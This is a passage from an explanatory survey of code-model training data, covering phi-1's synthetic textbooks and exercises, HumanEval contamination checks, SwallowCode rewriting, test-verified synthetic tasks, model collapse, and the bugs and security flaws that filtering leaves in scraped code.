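If Gunasekar and colleagues had just asked GPT-3.5 for many textbooks or exercises, it would probably have repeated the same concepts and solutions with minor changes, because language models tend to produce the most probable continuation. They borrowed a remedy from TinyStories, a dataset of synthetic children's stories, whose creators had told a language model to include randomly chosen words in each story. The phi-1 team varied the topic and intended audience of the textbooks, and mainly the function name in the exercises. They kept some details secret for commercial reasons and acknowledge that they had no good way to measure how varied the results were.

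### The gain from each ingredient

The team first trained a base model on the filtered code and textbooks, going through them about eight times. They then fine-tuned it on the exercises to produce phi-1, which has 1.3 billion parameters. They also trained a version with 350 million parameters. The table shows the share of HumanEval problems that the models solved at each stage:

| Training data | 350 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
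|---|---|---|
| Filtered code | 17.68% | – |
| Filtered code and textbooks | 20.12% | 29% |
| Filtered code and textbooks, then exercises | 45% | 50.6% |

In the smaller model, adding textbooks increased the number of solved problems from 29 to 33, a difference that could be due to chance. Fine-tuning on the exercises then raised the number to about 74. The same fine-tuning let the larger model solve about 35 more problems. Gunasekar and colleagues don't report a score for a model of that size trained on filtered code alone, so the textbooks' effect on the larger model is unknown.

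The paper's title, *Textbooks Are All You Need*, overstates the textbooks' contribution. By far the largest gain came from the exercises, which made up less than 3% of the data and had the same form as the test.

Fine-tuning on the exercises also seemed to make phi-1 better at using Pygame and Tkinter, libraries for games and windowed programs, although neither appears in the exercises. Gunasekar and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning helped the model organise what it had learned in pretraining. This would fit the view of Chen and colleagues that a code model can have abilities that its default output doesn't show and that a little fine-tuning brings out. However, the evidence is a handful of examples that Gunasekar's team selected rather than a systematic test.

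### Did the exercises contain the test?

The exercises were so similar in form to HumanEval that they could easily have included some of its problems. Gunasekar and colleagues first searched for descriptions that shared 13 consecutive words with a HumanEval problem. They found four matches, all of them false alarms.

A search of this kind misses problems that differ only in wording. One HumanEval problem asks for the two closest numbers in a list, and one of the exercises asks for the two closest holes on a line. Varying the function names changed the setting of the problem but not the algorithm, so the solutions are almost identical apart from the names.

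Such near-copies can raise a model's score substantially. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama, Meta's code model, on reworded HumanEval problems that a search for shared words would miss. Its score on HumanEval rose from 36.0% to 81.1%. They also found reworded versions of 12.8% of the HumanEval problems in CodeAlpaca, a dataset that GPT-3.5 generated, so a teacher model can reproduce parts of a benchmark without anyone intending it.

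Gunasekar and colleagues ran a stricter check of their own. They compared the embeddings and syntax trees of the exercises with those of HumanEval solutions, removed the exercises that were too similar, and retrained phi-1 on the rest. The filter removed 42,500 exercises (about 5%) at a similarity threshold of 0.95 and 354,000 (about 40%) at 0.80.

They also divided the HumanEval problems into those with a close match among the original exercises and those without. For comparison, they used StarCoder, which has 15.5 billion parameters, with a prompt that improves its score:

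| Threshold | HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1, retrained | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 71 with a close match | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| 0.95 | 93 others | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| 0.95 | All 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |
| 0.80 | 116 with a close match | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
| 0.80 | 48 others | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |
| 0.80 | All 164 | 50.6% | 45.1% | 41.5% |

The original phi-1 solved 83 problems and StarCoder solved 68. At the 0.95 threshold, phi-1's entire lead came from problems with a close match in its exercises, where it solved 58 and StarCoder solved 41. On the other problems, phi-1 solved 25 and StarCoder solved 27.

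The matched problems are also easier, which explains some of phi-1's success on them. StarCoder, which never trained on the exercises, solved the matched problems at twice the rate of the others.

After retraining without the closest matches, phi-1 no longer solved five of the matched problems but solved five others it had missed before, so its total stayed at 83. This is good evidence that the score didn't depend on memorising near-copies. After the heavier pruning, phi-1 solved 74 problems, six more than StarCoder. A difference that small could easily be chance, though Gunasekar and colleagues call it a large margin. It is still impressive that phi-1 kept up with a model about twelve times its size.

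The experiment doesn't show that phi-1 was better than StarCoder at programming in general. Even the heaviest pruning left more than half a million exercises in HumanEval's format, so phi-1 was still trained on far more tasks of this kind than StarCoder was. On the problems without a close match, the two models did about equally well at every threshold.

The pruning also covered only the exercises. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) cites a finding that 18.9% of HumanEval problems appear in The Stack, the main source of phi-1's filtered code. StarCoder was also trained on code from The Stack, so this overlap may have helped both models.

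### Tests on other problems

Gunasekar and colleagues also had a separate team write 50 new problems that were unlikely to appear in real code or programming exercises. One problem was to write a function that sorts and joins two lists, squares the numbers at even positions, drops those below a threshold and removes duplicates. The problem writers had no access to the exercises or the final model. GPT-4 graded each solution on its logic, so a nearly correct program could earn partial credit.

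| Model | Parameters | New problems, GPT-4 grade | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 52% | 51% |
| StarCoder | 15.5 billion | 51% | 34% |
| phi-1, smaller version | 350 million | 45% | 45% |
| phi-1 before the exercises | 1.3 billion | 37% | 29% |
| CodeGen | 16.1 billion | 38% | 29% |

Phi-1's lead over StarCoder shrank from 17 points on HumanEval to 1 on the new problems, and its smaller version, which had beaten StarCoder on HumanEval, fell behind it. These results don't support the paper's claims that phi-1 again scored significantly higher than StarCoder and that the models ranked in the same order as on HumanEval. The exercises still raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's grade from 37% to 52%, so their benefit extended to unfamiliar problems. But these problems also had HumanEval's format, and GPT-4's grades are weaker evidence than unit test results.

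Phi-1's successors did much worse on requests from real users than on HumanEval. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built *NaturalCodeBench* from queries to an online programming assistant, with 402 problems in Python and Java. Phi models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters solved 41.4% and 53.7% of HumanEval but only 1.2% and 4.2% of the new benchmark. StarCoder solved 40.8% of HumanEval and 13.2% of the new benchmark. On the Python problems in English, the phi models scored 3.8% and 3.1%, compared with 16.8% for StarCoder, so the Java problems don't explain the difference.

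Zhang and colleagues suggest that models with this pattern may be worse at generalising and following instructions, or that their training data may suit HumanEval too closely. The results can't show which explanation is right, and both may be. *LiveCodeBench* (2024), which introduces a benchmark of recently published programming problems, also found a group of models that did well on an extended HumanEval but not on the new benchmark.

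*LNE-Blocking* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure memorisation in phi-1 itself. The method prevents a model from choosing its preferred token at the first few positions of an answer, and blocks more positions if the model is very confident. A model that has learned a general solution should still reach a correct answer from a different start. Phi-1's HumanEval score fell from 52.4% to 27.4%, while the score of a model treated as uncontaminated fell only from 31.1% to 26.8%.

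Hou and colleagues consider overfitting a plausible explanation. But phi-1 is also unusually sensitive to small changes in its prompt, so an unfamiliar opening might make it fail even on a problem it hadn't memorised.

### Weaknesses of a tidy training set

Gunasekar and colleagues acknowledge that phi-1 specialises in Python and has learned little about less common libraries. They also acknowledge that it is worse than StarCoder at building complex applications, and that its output gets much worse when a prompt is long or contains grammatical mistakes.

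Some of phi-1's failures come from trivial changes in wording. Given a prompt in which a coordinate "stays unchanged", it set the coordinate to zero, but it wrote correct code when the wording was "x stays at x". In another test, it could define a neural network with three layers but failed with four until the team added a line importing the relevant library.

The team suspects that the exercises contained too many short prompts and that the filter had removed useful kinds of text. In the reweighting formula, untidy writing had a weight close to zero. This encourages neat output, but users don't write like textbooks, so the model had little practice with requests like theirs.

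GPT-3.5 also made many mistakes in the material it wrote. These may have done phi-1 little harm because they varied. Suppose GPT-3.5 solves some task correctly 60% of the time and makes each of eight different mistakes 5% of the time. A model that copies these proportions will still almost always give the correct answer at a low temperature, because that answer is much more common than any single mistake. If GPT-3.5 instead makes the same mistake 60% of the time, the new model will almost always repeat it. Varying the topics and function names doesn't protect against such consistent mistakes. Catching or avoiding them requires tests or a better teacher model. Gunasekar and colleagues expected significant gains from using GPT-4 to write the data.

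### How much of phi-1 came from its teacher

Training one model on the output of another, usually larger, model is called distillation. Much of phi-1's ability could have come from GPT-3.5 through the exercises. If so, the experiment would show how to make a small copy of an existing model for a narrow task, not how to train a good model without one.

Phi-1 scored 50.6% on HumanEval, slightly above GPT-3.5's 47%, but this doesn't rule out distillation. As Gunasekar and colleagues point out, a small model trained on only one kind of task can outperform a general teacher on it. Phi-1 was also trained on the filtered human writing and code.

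The format of the exercises probably accounts for some of the gain as well. Codex had gained about 9 points from training on correct standalone functions that were not written by a stronger model. Phi-1 gained more than twice as much from its exercises, but the models and datasets differ too much to attribute the extra gain to GPT-3.5. A direct test would be to fine-tune the same base model on human-written exercises in the same format.

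Microsoft's researchers later accepted much of this interpretation. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) write that earlier phi models "largely distill the capabilities of a teacher model", GPT-4. They argue that phi-4 goes further, because it beat its teacher, GPT-4o, on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. But phi-4 scored lower than GPT-4o on HumanEval (82.6% compared with 90.6%), so this argument doesn't extend to code.

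### From phi-1 to phi-4

Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, whereas phi-1 was trained on 50 billion. Synthetic data made up 40% of phi-4's training tokens and rewritten web pages another 15%. The rest was ordinary web text (15%), code (20%, some of it also synthetic), and sources such as books and academic papers (10%).

The developers also changed how they produced synthetic data, using 50 broad types of dataset instead of two and basing the new material on passages from real web pages, books and code. They ran and tested the synthetic code, whereas phi-1's developers had accepted a high error rate. Abdin and colleagues report that even minor errors in the source passages could severely damage the resulting synthetic documents. They also improved decontamination compared with earlier phi models.

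The "Phi-4 Technical Report" describes a test of whether synthetic data could replace web text entirely. A 13-billion-parameter model was trained on synthetic data alone, with each source repeated more than 20 times. Compared with phi-3-medium, an earlier model trained partly on web text, it scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval and 5.0 higher on MBPP, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. When rewritten web pages made up half of the training data, the gains on code were slightly larger and the loss on TriviaQA fell to 7.7 points. The synthetic data was also newer than phi-3's, so the gains may come from better synthetic data rather than from removing web text.

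A second experiment compared data mixtures while keeping the share of code fixed. A mixture that gave synthetic data more weight than phi-4's final recipe scored 6.1 points lower on HumanEval and 0.4 points higher on MBPP. So adding more synthetic text doesn't always improve results, even for programming.

Other researchers tested phi-4 on harder problems than HumanEval's, taken from the programming competition site Codeforces. In *Code Generation with Small Language Models* (2025), phi-4 solved 48.3% of them at the first attempt in Python, while the next-best small model solved 15.5%. Textbooks alone can't explain this result, since phi-4's developers had changed the whole training recipe and added extensive post-training. According to *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), two later versions that reason at length before answering improved by a further 25% or more on LiveCodeBench.

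### Later tests of synthetic textbooks

Later experiments support phi-1's use of exercises more clearly than its emphasis on textbooks. In *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025), researchers fine-tuned phi-2, the 2.7-billion-parameter model in the series, on 25,000 synthetic programming tasks with written reasoning. Its HumanEval score rose from 45.7% to 56.1%, and from 40.9% to 51.8% with stricter tests. Its MBPP score rose by only 2.9 points. Fine-tuning on a smaller collection of problems from LeetCode, a site for practising job-interview questions, helped very little.

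In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested textbooks as a replacement for web text. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to write short textbook chapters for varied audiences, based on outlines drawn from web pages. They then trained models on textbooks, unfiltered web text or a mixture of the two, and measured how well each model predicted 14 kinds of English text and a set of Wikipedia articles.

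The models trained only on textbooks did notably worse than those trained on web text. At 1 billion parameters, a model trained on a mixture with one-third textbooks overtook one trained on web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a model trained on a mixture with two-thirds textbooks never did. For small models with little training data, the best share of textbooks was often below 5%.

These results don't contradict phi-1, whose pretraining data was mostly filtered human material, with textbooks making up at most about one-seventh. They are also weak evidence about programming, because Kang and colleagues left code out of the evaluation. A model trained on textbooks may predict ordinary web pages badly and still write good functions. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence of a limit on quantity in mathematics, reporting that gains from synthetic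 data level off at around 300 billion tokens.

A more recent study does measure the effect on code. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rephrasing*, generated 686,000 textbooks on more than 15,000 subjects. For each subject, they collected passages from an existing corpus, grouped them by topic and had a language model plan a table of contents. Another model then wrote each section from about ten source passages. They varied the audience, as phi-1's developers did, and also the style, from blog post to encyclopedia article.

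They continued training a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, on 200 billion tokens. Books made up 8% of the data, and only this part differed between runs. One run used the complete synthetic textbooks and another used the same text split into separate sections. A third used individually rewritten source documents, and a fourth used ordinary books. These are the scores on code, in per cent:

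| Benchmark | Complete textbooks | Separate sections | Rewritten documents | Ordinary books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 69.75 | 64.60 | 67.08 | 65.84 |
| MBPP+ | 69.07 | 68.00 | 67.11 | 66.31 |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.65 | 25.50 | 24.27 | 25.88 |
| BigCodeBench | 46.84 | 45.44 | 45.61 | 46.58 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 19.59 | 16.22 | 16.22 | 20.95 |
| Average | 46.18 | 43.95 | 44.06 | 45.11 |

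Keeping each textbook whole improved every score compared with splitting it into sections. This suggests that the order of a textbook's material contributes to its value, an effect that phi-1's experiments didn't test. When the textbooks were split, the synthetic text did worse on average than ordinary books.

The complete textbooks beat ordinary books by 3.9 points on HumanEval+ and 2.8 on MBPP+, the extended versions of the two short-function benchmarks. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks use libraries more heavily, the difference was only 0.3 points, and on LiveCodeBench and the harder part of BigCodeBench the ordinary books did slightly better. Tao and colleagues trained each version only once, so differences of this size may be due to chance. The textbooks also covered every academic field, not just programming, so a collection about software might have helped more with the harder tasks.

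## Rewriting public code and generating code checked by tests

A badly written file may do something that few other files do, and removing it loses that example. A language model can instead rewrite the file, keeping its content but improving its names, structure, documentation or algorithm. Unlike reweighting, rewriting can produce code that the corpus lacks. The rewritten code also stays closer to real programs than phi-1's exercises, which GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch.

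### The four stages of SwallowCode

In 2025, a team in Tokyo released SwallowCode, a dataset of 16.1 billion tokens of Python. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* describes how the team made it by applying two filters and then two rewrites to the Python files in The Stack v2's training set.

The first filter ran every file through the Python 3.10 compiler and dropped those with syntax errors. This removed 9.7% of about 41 million files, far more than the 0.7% that Kocetkov and colleagues found in their sample from the first edition. Code written for Python 2 may explain part of the difference, since much of it is invalid in Python 3.

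The second filter used Pylint, a linter that rates Python files on a scale up to 10. The team switched off its checks on names, line length and missing documentation. They also lowered the scores of files with many comments, because some "Python" files were mostly prose. Removing files that scored below 7 cut the total by another third, to 24.1 million.

Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, then rewrote the files. For the style rewrite, the model was prompted to rate each file against ten criteria from Google's Python style guide, suggest improvements and write an improved version. The criteria cover descriptive names, type annotations (labels for the kind of value a variable holds), error handling and functions with a single purpose.

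Models trained on these files still called functions that didn't exist, chose slow algorithms and wrote trivial programs. The team therefore added another rewrite, which asked Llama to make each file self-contained and efficient, and to make overly simple code more educational and useful. When the team put all the instructions into one prompt, Llama followed only some of them.

Suppose a function called `f` finds repeated items in a list by comparing every pair, and reports them with a helper from another file. The style rewrite might rename it `find_duplicates` and describe its input and output. The self-contained rewrite might write out the missing helper and use a set to track the items already seen, so that doubling the list's length would roughly double the running time instead of quadrupling it.

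### What each stage added

To test each stage, the team continued the pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B for 50 billion tokens. About 8 billion of these were code, and only the code differed between runs. The scores are percentages:

| Python code in the training data | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| The Stack v2, unchanged | 36.9 | 31.4 |
| After the syntax check | 37.9 | 31.1 |
| After the linter filter | 39.5 | 33.2 |
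| After the style rewrite | 48.6 | 41.1 |
| After the self-contained rewrite | 54.0 | 48.1 |
| Stack-Edu, for comparison | 37.0 | 32.0 |

The two filters together added 2.6 points on HumanEval, and the two rewrites added 14.5. Scores within a single run often moved by a point or two between checkpoints, which makes the effect of each filter uncertain but is too small to explain the gain from rewriting. Applying the style rewrite to unfiltered files still gave 46.5% on HumanEval, so the filters contributed little to the result.

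The team also had Llama 3.3 70B score the linter-filtered files by the same style criteria, and trained on those that scored 6 or more. HumanEval stayed at 39.5%, and HumanEval+ rose by less than a point. Scoring took about 19,500 hours of GPU time. The style rewrite took about 23,700, or 22% more, and produced a far larger gain. It still used about 15 times as much GPU time as one of the 50-billion-token training runs, which took 1,580 hours.

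SwallowCode also outperformed Stack-Edu with a model from a different family. After 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining, Qwen2 7B scored 49.6% on HumanEval with SwallowCode and 39.3% with Stack-Edu.

On MBPP, however, the style rewrite lowered the score by about 10 points. Some MBPP tests call functions with unconventional names, such as `is_Power_Of_Two`. Because every rewritten file followed the same conventions, models trained on them tended to write `is_power_of_two` instead, and the tests couldn't find the function. The team regarded this as a flaw in the benchmark and dropped MBPP from its evaluation. But programmers working on an existing project also need to match its names exactly, even when those names break the style guide.

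### Rewriting in later models

Several developers have since adopted the method. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the chip company NVIDIA reports using Qwen3 32B to rewrite all the raw Python files in its model's training data, with SwallowCode's two prompts and a similar one of its own. NVIDIA checked the results for syntax errors and used Pylint to measure whether the code had improved. It also translated the Python files into C++, which made the model better at writing C++.

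*JoyAI-LLM Flash* extends rewriting to 20 programming languages in a single pass. The developers checked the rewritten files with the same rules and scoring model as ordinary code and kept only those that scored above 7. This may catch files where the rewriting model failed to follow some of its instructions. The SwallowCode team avoided that risk by using two passes.

Rewritten code usually supplements the originals. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose main training phase included three passes over NVIDIA's collection of real code and two over the synthetic versions. The synthetic versions include rewrites, translations, code reviews, questions with answers, and student-teacher dialogues. A later phase added the second version of SwallowCode.

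daVinci-LLM tested filtering on code and rewriting on mathematical web text. Filtering code by a model's scores raised the average on code benchmarks by 1.16 points. For the rewriting test, Qwen3 235B cleaned and reorganised the mathematical text. After training on 500 billion tokens, the score on MATH, which contains competition problems, was 45.0% with the rewritten text and 38.0% with the original. The gain on GSM8K, which contains simpler word problems, was 1.4 points, and the average for code rose by only 0.35 points.

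*daVinci-LLM* concludes that transforming content does more than filtering it. That may be true, but the SwallowCode experiments are better evidence for code because they compared the two methods on the same files. The limits on rewriting also differed, since *daVinci-LLM* defines refinement as faithful to the source, with no outside knowledge, whereas SwallowCode's last prompt invites the model to add material.

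### Better code or a stronger teacher

Llama 3.3 70B is much larger than the 8-billion-parameter model that learned from its rewrites, so some of the gain probably comes from distillation. The SwallowCode paper argues that the dataset contains only code, with no instructions or replies, so it can't have taught the smaller model to follow instructions. But the smaller model could have learned programming skills from the rewrites, such as choosing an algorithm that suits a problem.

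In the scoring experiment, the 70-billion-parameter model rated the files without changing them, and the trained model barely improved. The gain from rewriting must therefore have come from the text the larger model wrote rather than from its ratings of the files. This is consistent with distillation, but also with the simpler explanation that the rewritten files were better.

The choice of rewriter also matters. *Olmo 3* describes CraneCode, a dataset made with SwallowCode's prompts but a different rewriter, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. In runs of 5 billion tokens, CraneCode raised the HumanEval score by 5.0 points and SwallowCode raised it by 10.3. If only the prompts mattered, these gains should have been about equal. With 12.5 billion tokens, CraneCode's gain grew to 13.5 points.

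An experiment on web text shows that editing can help even when it only removes text. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RefineX*, had Qwen2.5 72B clean up web pages, compared its versions with the originals, and kept only the deletions. They then trained a small model to predict which passages to delete. Models with 750 million parameters, trained from scratch on 20 billion tokens of the resulting text, did 2.6% to 7.2% better on average than models trained on text from other methods. These models can't have copied the larger model's prose, but they did benefit from its choices of what to delete. Applying the method to code would be harder, since deleting one line can break a program.

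A direct control for SwallowCode would be to have Llama 3.1 8B rewrite the files itself and then train on the results. If it improved nearly as much, the form of the code would explain most of the gain; otherwise, the stronger teacher would. The team did not run this experiment.

Similarity to the test may account for another part, since the two rewrites make the code look more like HumanEval's problems by adding descriptions and removing dependencies on other files. The rewriter might also have reproduced memorised HumanEval problems. The team searched for exact copies and for files with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8 to a HumanEval prompt, and found none. But that search would miss reworded problems, and Yang and colleagues had shown that training on these can more than double a model's score. A further check used problems published after the rewriter's training data ended, but it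 covered only mathematics.

### When a rewrite changes the program

A language model can break working code when it rewrites it. *Multi-level Code Optimization via Mixture of Prompts* (2026) reports tests in which language models rewrote correct human solutions to make them faster. With a prompt that asked the model to reason step by step, only 55% to 66% of the new programs were correct, depending on the benchmark. The paper's own method, Optimo, includes a correctness check and raised the share of correct programs to between 85% and 99%. The paper notes that this check can still miss errors, because each problem has a limited number of test cases.

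Making code faster requires deeper changes than renaming variables, so the style rewrite probably broke fewer programs. In SwallowCode's last stage, however, the team also prompted the model for more efficient algorithms. They checked 100,000 rewritten files for syntax errors and found them in 0.73% after the style rewrite and 0.46% after the self-contained one, but did not test whether the programs still behaved as before.

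A model can learn from rewritten code that behaves differently from the original if the new code is correct and matches its new description. Problems arise when the code and the description disagree, or when the rewriter tidies up a program but leaves its bug in place. For example, a rewrite could give the temperature function from *Seed-Coder* clearer names and type annotations but still leave it unable to print "Freezing".

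### Codex-S and recorded test runs

Running a program checks it more directly than reading it does. In 2021, Chen and colleagues used this method to build Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct standalone functions. They collected about 10,000 problems with solutions from programming contest and interview practice websites. These sites often hide their full test suites, so the team wrote tests from the examples in the problem statements and found more test cases by submitting wrong answers.

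They took about 40,000 more problems from open-source projects, many of which run their tests automatically after each change. The team ran these tests in an isolated environment and recorded the inputs and outputs of every function called. If a function received "My Post" and returned "my-post", that pair could become a test for any new version of the function. But if a bug made the recorded output wrong, a correct version of the function would fail the test.

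Few of the millions of available functions were usable. Some took no input or returned nothing, and most of the objects that programs pass around while running can't be saved and reloaded unless the whole project is installed.

To remove problems with unclear descriptions, the team also had the largest Codex model try each problem 100 times, and dropped the problem if no attempt passed the tests. They repeated this several times to catch functions that give different results on different runs. This filter removes many problems whose descriptions and tests disagree, but it also removes problems that are merely too hard, from which the model might have learned the most.

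Codex-S scored higher than Codex models of the same size by an average of 6.5 points on pass@1 and 15.1 on pass@100.

### Generating the tasks and the tests

Contest websites have a limited supply of problems, many of which are already in training sets or benchmarks. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead generated all the tasks, solutions and tests. They used the data for post-training, not pretraining.

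GPT-4o first extracted features, such as algorithms and data structures, from 10,000 contest solutions. Another OpenAI model combined compatible features into new problems. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B then wrote several solutions to each problem, with their reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 also produced test inputs.

Nobody had written the correct answers, so the team ran all the solutions on each input and treated the most common output as correct. If five of eight programs return 12 and the others return 10, 11 and 13, 12 becomes the expected output. On existing contest problems, voting this way with eight solutions gave the right answer 94.7% of the time. The team chose the solution that did best on half of the tests, giving more weight to difficult inputs, and used the other half to confirm the choice.

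GPT-5 also attempted every task. The team discarded any task where it passed none of the tests, assuming that the task was ambiguous or incomplete. This removed about 36.9% of tasks.

To measure the value of these checks, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on 64,000 tasks, with either unchecked or verified solutions, and tested it on LiveCodeBench:

| Model | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 17.5% |
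| 64,000 tasks, unchecked solutions | 47.0% |
| 64,000 tasks, verified solutions | 53.4% |
| 200,000 tasks, verified solutions | 60.3% |

The model gained 29.5 points from unchecked solutions, and verification added another 6.4. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating the reasoning and code of much stronger models. Checking 200,000 tasks required 1.6 million solutions and 24 million program runs. For the same total number of solutions, using more tasks with one solution each worked better than using fewer tasks with several.

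The checks left a fair number of errors. People who examined 150 of the tasks judged 10% to be poorly defined, and found that 12.7% of the chosen solutions and 12.7% of the expected test outputs were wrong. Voting works well when programs make different mistakes, but if most of them are based on the same misreading of a problem, it selects the wrong answer. Wu and colleagues kept their most reliable tasks for a later stage of training, in which the model is rewarded for passing tests, because wrong tests do more damage there.

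Developers now use similar methods for the hardest contest problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes two models trained on curated problems and synthetic reasoning. The smaller model was also rewarded for code that ran correctly.

### Code that tests do not cover

Passing a test shows that a program gave the expected output for a particular input. A sorting function can pass every test and still fail on an empty list if no test includes one. These tests also don't check whether the code is readable, and they rarely check whether it can withstand an attack.

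Contest problems suit this method because each solution is a single program that reads some input and prints an answer. Much of the code in a repository needs a database, a network connection, a device or the rest of the project to run. Wu and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to work on whole repositories. Selecting only code that passes tests would leave out most of this repository code, so the training data would contain many algorithms and few device drivers. Rewriting can be applied to far more files, but it doesn't include running them to check that they work.

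### Model-written code in public repositories

Programmers also publish code that a model wrote for them, and it ends up in training sets unintentionally. Codex's training data predates GitHub Copilot, but *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists 173 billion tokens of new GitHub code dating from as late as 30 September 2025, when many programmers were using code models. Repositories seldom record which functions a model wrote, so model developers can't easily filter this code out.

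One fear is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rarer patterns in human writing. In the encryption example, sampling at a low temperature raised the share of insecure ECB code from 60% to 88%. If the next model trained only on this output and generated code in the same way, the share would exceed 99.9%.

The result is less extreme if human code stays in the training set. Suppose that 80% of each new training set is human code with the original proportions and 20% comes from the latest model. The ECB share of the training set then rises from 60% to 66% and settles at about 67%. If model-written code makes up 60% of the training set instead, the share settles at 84%. The same process would increase the safe option's share if most human code already used it.

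Experiments show that one round of training on deliberately generated code can help. In one SwallowCode run, a model trained on an even mix of linter-filtered human code and rewritten versions of it scored 41.2% on HumanEval, slightly above the 39.5% for human code alone. The unchecked solutions in X-Coder's experiment helped far more. But in both cases the code came from models stronger than the one being trained. Public repositories also contain the output of older and weaker models, which a new model has less to learn from.

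The proportion of human-written material probably matters too. Kang and colleagues' synthetic textbooks helped when mixed with enough web text but not on their own, although those tests did not include code.

Public code also differs from raw model output because people decide what to publish. A programmer will often run a generated function, fix it if it fails, and discard it if it can't be fixed. These checks make the code that passes them more common in the next training set. But they catch only the faults that the programmer notices, and a program that encrypts data with the insecure ECB mode runs without error.

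## Bugs and security flaws that filtering leaves behind

Tidy code can pass filtering rules, linters and quality scoring and still contain bugs or security flaws, because such flaws often aren't visible in the file itself.

### Why correctness is hard to check

No general procedure can decide whether a program is correct. This follows from a result, going back to Alan Turing's work in 1936, that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever finish running. Suppose a function runs some program P and then returns the right answer. The function is correct only if P finishes, so a checker that could judge every such function could also determine whether any program finishes. Every real checker therefore misses some flaws, raises some false alarms or sometimes gives no answer.

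Correctness also depends on what the code is for, which many files don't state. The line `return price * 0.9` is right if the shop gives a 10% discount and wrong if it gives 15%.

Static analysers, which inspect code without running it, search for patterns that usually indicate a flaw. They can easily find a call to an outdated encryption function, but a missing permission check is much harder to detect because there is no suspicious line to match.

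The definition of a flaw also varies between tools. In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) ran the analyser Semgrep on 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack and found issues in 4.98% of them. They contrast this with an earlier study that used the linter Pylint and found problems in 39% to 97% of the functions in three smaller datasets, most often bad indentation and overlong lines. Improta and colleagues also inspected 400 of Semgrep's warnings by hand and judged 97.75% to be correct, so Semgrep raised few false alarms, but the check didn't measure how many flaws it missed.

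Some flaws depend on code in another file. Semgrep warns about expressions such as `self.is_ready`, which may be missing the parentheses of a function call. If `is_ready` is a method, Python returns the method itself, which always counts as true, so the check passes even when something isn't ready. If `is_ready` is a stored value, the line is fine. The definition may be in a different file, which a filter that reads one file at a time can't check.

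Developers can also train a model to detect vulnerabilities. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) reports results for several versions of such a detector. Averaged over four test sets, one version found 63% of the vulnerable samples, and 64% of the samples it flagged were vulnerable.

The second figure would be much lower in a real corpus, where vulnerable files are rarer. Suppose a detector flags 63% of vulnerable files and 35% of safe ones, which would give about the same figures on a test set where half the files are vulnerable. In a corpus of 10,000 files, of which 1% are vulnerable, it would flag 63 vulnerable files and 3,465 safe ones. Deleting every flagged file would remove about a third of the corpus and leave 37 vulnerable files in it.

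*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) reports that ordinary code models prompted to find security flaws tended to label code as secure. The models were three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama, and their accuracy had no clear relation to their size.

Running tests would reveal some of the flaws that filters miss, but most files in a scraped corpus have no tests that run outside the original project.

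### Fixes recorded in later commits

Project histories can also reveal bugs, because a file that a programmer changed in a commit labelled "fix memory leak" probably had a bug before the change. Jahanshahi and Mockus used such commits to search The Stack v2 for flawed code, in the same audit that checked its licences.

The researchers' archive of version histories, World of Code, links each commit to the old and new versions of the files it changed. For every file in the dataset, they looked for a commit in any public project that had replaced it with a newer version. They counted the commit as a fix if its message contained a word such as "fix", "bug", "error" or "patch". To find security fixes, they searched the messages for CVE numbers, which identify publicly catalogued vulnerabilities.

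The results below come from random samples of the full dataset and of the smaller, more heavily filtered training set:

| Measure | Full dataset | Smaller set |
|---|---|---|
| Files with a newer version | 17.30% | 10.18% |
| Updated files that a fix had changed | 17.31% | 14.36% |
| Fixed files whose fix named a CVE | 2.36% | 1.88% |

By these figures, about 1.3 million of the smaller set's 87 million files (1.5%) were versions that someone had since fixed. The share in the full dataset was about 3%, so deduplication and filtering roughly halved it.

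Jahanshahi and Mockus then searched the whole smaller set for security fixes. They found 19,944 files with a later version whose commit named a CVE, with 6,947 different CVEs named in all. These files make up only about one in 4,400, but they already had fixes. The median date of the commits that updated files in the dataset was June 2020, almost four years before the dataset's release.

These counts depend on what programmers wrote in their commit messages. Jahanshahi and Mockus checked 20 randomly chosen commits and found that three were not clearly bug fixes. The search also misses every fix with a message such as "update parser" and every vulnerability that a programmer repaired without naming its CVE.

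A single commit can also change many files that were never vulnerable. If a project upgrades a bundled library because of one vulnerable function, the commit may replace dozens of the library's files. In the sample of the full dataset, 845 commits that named a CVE changed 20,765 files, an average of about 25 each, compared with nine in the smaller set's sample. The 19,944 files are therefore candidates for investigation, and some will turn out to be harmless.

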